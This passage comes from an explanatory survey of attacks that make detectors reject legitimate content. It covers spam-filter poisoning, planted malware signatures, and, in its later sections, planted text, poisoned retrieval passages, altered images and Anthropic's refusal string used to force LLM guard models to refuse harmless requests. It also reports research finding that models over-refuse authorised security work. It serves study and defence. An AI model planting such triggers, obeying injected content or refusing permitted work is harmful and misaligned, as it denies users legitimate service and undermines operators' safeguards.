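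The designer still has to estimate the attacker's costs and gains. Underestimating the costs is safe, because a model that resists an attack at a low cost also resists it at a higher one. The estimate of the gains is more doubtful, since Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain. That fits a fraudster who disappears with the money, but a loan is worth far less than its amount to someone who intends to repay it. The average profits of $400,000 to $600,000 that they report for attacks on home loans are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary applicants gain by improving their paperwork.

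They also assumed that the attacker can change each feature independently, but on a real application the claimed job has to fit the claimed income. *CaFA* (2025) develops attacks that account for costs and obey such constraints between database columns. *FraudBench* (2026) also checks whether each attack is feasible. It compares three families of models and four defence configurations on four public financial datasets, so that differences in test procedure aren't mistaken for differences in robustness.

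Accuracy and the attacker's profit don't fully measure the harm that such a defence does to honest applicants. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on features that a fraudster could fake, such as education or employment. A genuine degree then counts for less, and the applicant may have to make up the difference elsewhere. To measure this harm, a lender would have to calculate the social burden before and after hardening the model, which requires knowing how hard it is for honest people, as well as criminals, to change their applications.

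## Attacks that make a detector reject legitimate content

In most of the cases so far, the attacker wanted a harmful item to pass as harmless. Fleshman and colleagues relied on this when they argued that hardly anyone tries to get harmless programs flagged. But several kinds of people could gain from a false positive:

- A company bidding for a contract may want the customer's spam filter to block rival bids.
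- A censor may want messages on some subject to vanish into spam folders.
- A spammer may want a filter to block so much real mail that users switch it off.
- An intruder may want a virus scanner to delete the log that recorded his visit.

Such an attacker can tamper with the training data, or he can add something to the item he wants blocked.

### Making ordinary words look like spam

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the training data of SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns a score for each word from labelled mail, then combines the scores of a message's most significant words to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its users receive.

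The attacker sends the organisation emails full of words that occur in legitimate mail. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, and the next round of training raises the spam score of every word in them. The filter is then more likely to reject anyone's legitimate email if it contains those words. A good word attack instead adds such words to a spam message to get that message past the filter.

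A simplified version of the word score shows why a few emails are enough. Let s be the share of spam messages that contain a word and h the share of legitimate messages that do. The score is

s / (s + h).

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 messages of each kind, and a colleague's surname appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. The attacker then sends 100 emails that include the name. The fraction of spam containing it, s, rises to 100/5,100, or about 0.020, while the fraction of legitimate messages containing it, h, stays at 0.004. The score rises to 0.83. The attack emails make up 1% of the training data, but they outnumber the earlier messages containing the name by five to one.

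Adding a word to an attack email never lowers another word's score, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. They tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When emails containing the Usenet list made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and Nelson and colleagues considered it unusable.

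The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. An operator who checked message lengths would probably have noticed them.

An attacker who wants to block one message can use far fewer words. In a focused attack, a bidder might fill his emails with the names of a rival company, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen messages and an inbox of 5,000. A well-informed attacker kept the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 300 attack emails and only 30% of the message's words guessed correctly, the filter's classification still changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 emails and half the words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified 32%. The sample was small, but the attack clearly works without a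 copy of the rival's bid.

### Two defences for the training data

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains small filters with and without the message and compares their errors on other mail. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these numbers rejected every dictionary email and no ordinary spam, though the test included only 120 ordinary spam messages.

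The same defence couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. The attack emails make the filter misclassify a message that hasn't arrived yet, so tests on existing mail may not detect the effect.

The second defence adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the operator can use part of the training data to find new thresholds that separate them. With this defence, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. Users would have to look through the spam themselves, which is what a spammer attacking the filter wants.

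These experiments are old, and a large email provider trains on far more mail than one organisation does, so it would be much harder for an attacker to control 1% of the training data. A focused attack might still work where a provider also trains a personal filter for each user.

### Harmless files that match malware signatures

Antivirus products still use signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016) studied whether an attacker could insert such patterns into harmless data so that the victim's own scanner would block or delete it. They worked out signatures for four commercial scanners by altering malware samples and observing when each scanner stopped detecting them. On average, simple combinations of byte patterns could approximate 38% of these signatures. Some patterns were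 pieces of text with little connection to what the malware did.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can make a malware scanner flag legitimate content to cover up attempts to guess a password, delete a user's emails, or remove browser cookies so that other attacks are easier. Only 8% of the simple signatures matched patterns that more than one product detected. An attacker could therefore write an email that passes the mail server's scanner but triggers the one on the recipient's computer.

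Eight years later, researchers at the security company SafeBreach reported a similar weakness in products from Microsoft and Kaspersky. In their example, a website saves registration form entries to a database. If a visitor submits text that matches a signature, Microsoft Defender may delete the whole database. The researchers found that the security tools offered no way to undo such deletions, according to Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024).

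Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* reports that the attack remained possible after patches, but that criminals first need access to the files or databases. In SafeBreach's example, a public form provides enough access. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the findings to some extent but decided not to pursue them further. The researchers' demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it.

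A signature that matches a byte pattern anywhere in a file is a very simple monotone detector, because once the pattern is present, no other content can cancel the match. An attacker can therefore get a harmless file rejected by adding the pattern to it. This doesn't work against a signature based on a hash, a short fingerprint of a complete file, because adding content to a harmless file won't give it the fingerprint of a known virus.

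### Why innocent content can't repair a monotone score

Let h be the features of a harmless item. An outsider adds harmful-looking features, which gives h', and the owner then adds innocent content, which gives h''. Both of them have only added features, so h ≤ h' ≤ h''. For a monotone detector f, it follows that

f(h) ≤ f(h') ≤ f(h'').

If the outsider's addition pushes the score over the threshold, nothing the owner adds can bring it back down. The outsider is certain to succeed if he can add every feature of an item that the detector already flags.

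The four-word spam filter from the section on email can serve as an example. Its ordinary version gave "prize" +2.0, "claim" +1.5, "meeting" −1.2 and "attached" −1.0. The non-negative version gave "prize" 1.6, "claim" 1.1 and the other two words 0. Both flag messages that score 2.0 or more. Suppose a club sends its members a newsletter that automatically includes comments from its website, and a stranger posts a comment containing "claim" and "prize":

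| Newsletter | Ordinary filter | Non-negative filter |
|---|---|---|
| With "meeting", before the comment | −1.2 | 0 |
| With the stranger's comment | 2.3 (flagged) | 2.7 (flagged) |
| After the editor also adds "attached" | 1.3 | 2.7 (flagged) |
| After the editor deletes the comment | −2.2 | 0 |

The stranger's comment can get the newsletter flagged by either the ordinary filter or the non-negative one. The editor can fix the ordinary filter's score by adding a word, but with the non-negative filter he has to find and remove the comment. A designer can't let the editor lower the score by adding words without letting spammers do the same, because the filter receives the same words whoever wrote them.

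These attacks matter more when outsiders can write into the item being checked. They can add text to newsletters with comments, web pages, shared documents, logs and databases. They normally can't change somebody else's email in transit, or alter a signed program without invalidating its signature. A rival can publish a copy of an app with malicious strings added, but a detector that flags the copy can still pass the original.

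Such copies could also do harm if they entered the training data labelled as harmless. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that someone might poison MalSets this way and that monotonicity doesn't prevent it. A dictionary attack could harm a non-negative filter more than SpamBayes, though Nelson and colleagues didn't test such a filter. Innocent words that previously had zero weight would gain positive weights, and no words in legitimate mail could offset them.

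### Planted text that makes a language model refuse

Companies that offer language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a guard model, a separate classifier that inspects requests and answers. Most research on attacks concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests past these safeguards, but an outsider can also try to make the safeguards refuse harmless requests.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) assumed an attacker who can insert a short text into the template that a victim's software adds to every request. They searched automatically for texts that trigger the safeguard without looking obviously dangerous to a person. When the attacker had full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, about 30 characters were enough to block over 97% of harmless requests. Without that knowledge, the attack blocked about 85% when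 the text was in a fixed position. It blocked less than 16% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacker must first get into the victim's software or persuade the victim to install a bad template, and someone with that much access could often do more harm in other ways.

Planting text in documents is easier. Many services search a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and give them to the model along with the question. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, added passages that combine a likely question with an obviously forbidden request. When a user asked that question, the search found the planted passage and the model often refused to answer. In this version of the attack, the attacker knew neither the search method nor the model, and planted one passage per question. The table shows how often it worked for four of the eight models on three collections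 of questions:

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 97% | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini | 91% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% |

The search found most of the planted passages in all three collections, so GPT-4's rates were lower mainly because it often answered the question anyway. All four models are old, and the rates may not apply to current ones. The attacker also has to guess which questions people will ask.

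Attackers can also use pictures. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) imagine a competing provider who posts slightly altered photographs of pets or landscapes online, so that the guard model rejects requests that include them. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four guard models, although the attacker didn't know what users would write alongside the pictures. It did require full knowledge of the guard model, which is realistic for models that anyone can download. Limiting the norm of the alterations makes sense in this threat model, because people will stop sharing a picture that looks damaged. Shi and colleagues add that users frustrated by the rejections may disable the safeguard.

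The clearest examples outside a laboratory exploited a test feature rather than a classifier's mistake. Anthropic had published a string that made its model Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handles refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get this string into a document or a tool's output could stop the model. If the software kept the string in its conversation history, every later request failed too. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom (2026) reports that someone put the string on clawtom's Wikipedia talk page, and an automated session then ended every time it fetched the page. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr describes how website owners, who mean no harm to users, can use the string to keep Claude from reading their pages. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

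A forced refusal can also help a harmful item pass. Olejnik gives the example of an automated review of documents or source code, where a file containing the string makes the model stop before it has checked anything. Whether the file then gets through depends on how the surrounding software handles a missing verdict. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a related attack in which planted text makes a guard model spend excessive computing time on its verdict. This attack can succeed even if the guard then blocks the text.

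### Replies, and which of them help evaders

An obvious defense against these attacks is an allowlist of content that the detector must not block. This is safe if the list identifies each file by its hash, because malware can't replace the file without changing the hash. But logs and databases change constantly, so their owners would have to exempt a file name or folder instead, and an attacker could evade detection by giving malware that name or putting it in that folder. An allowlist of email addresses has the same problem if attackers can forge an address or take over its account.

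Verified senders and publishers are a stronger basis for exemptions. But if a publisher's digital signature overrides every sign of danger, anyone who steals the signing key can get malware through. Trusted updates can also fail. SC Media reports that in a 2023 demonstration, SafeBreach researchers hijacked Defender's malware-signature updates to make it ignore malware or delete harmless files. Microsoft had patched the flaw that April. A publisher's signature also doesn't cover what strangers later type into the program's database.

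For language models, a user's authorisation has to be verified outside the conversation, because a model that accepted users' claims to be authorised would also accept them from criminals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that telling a model that one is authorised to do security work doesn't reliably reduce refusals and may increase them, which is inconvenient for honest security workers.

Letting people appeal rejections to a human leaves the detector's rule unchanged, so it gives evaders little help if trained reviewers make the decision. But human review is slow, and an attacker can cause more false positives than the reviewers can handle. The scanner must also quarantine suspicious data instead of deleting it. If users review their own blocked mail, they see the spam that the filter caught and may believe some of it.

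Checks on training data can weaken the remedy for good word attacks, though they don't exempt anything from detection. Lowd and Meek restored their filters by retraining them on spam padded with innocent words. A strict check might reject padded spam because it resembles a dictionary email, which also contains many innocent words, and the filter would then never learn to recognise it. Nelson and colleagues' check passed all the ordinary spam they tried, but they didn't test it on padded spam.

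Some technical fixes make evasion easier. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against their attack on guard models. The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time, and the share of unsafe requests the guards caught fell below 30%.

When several people contribute to one item, the operator could instead score each contribution separately and remove only the flagged ones. The club's newsletter would then go out without the stranger's comment. This keeps the monotone guarantee within each contribution, but an attacker could split a harmful message across several comments that each stay below the threshold.
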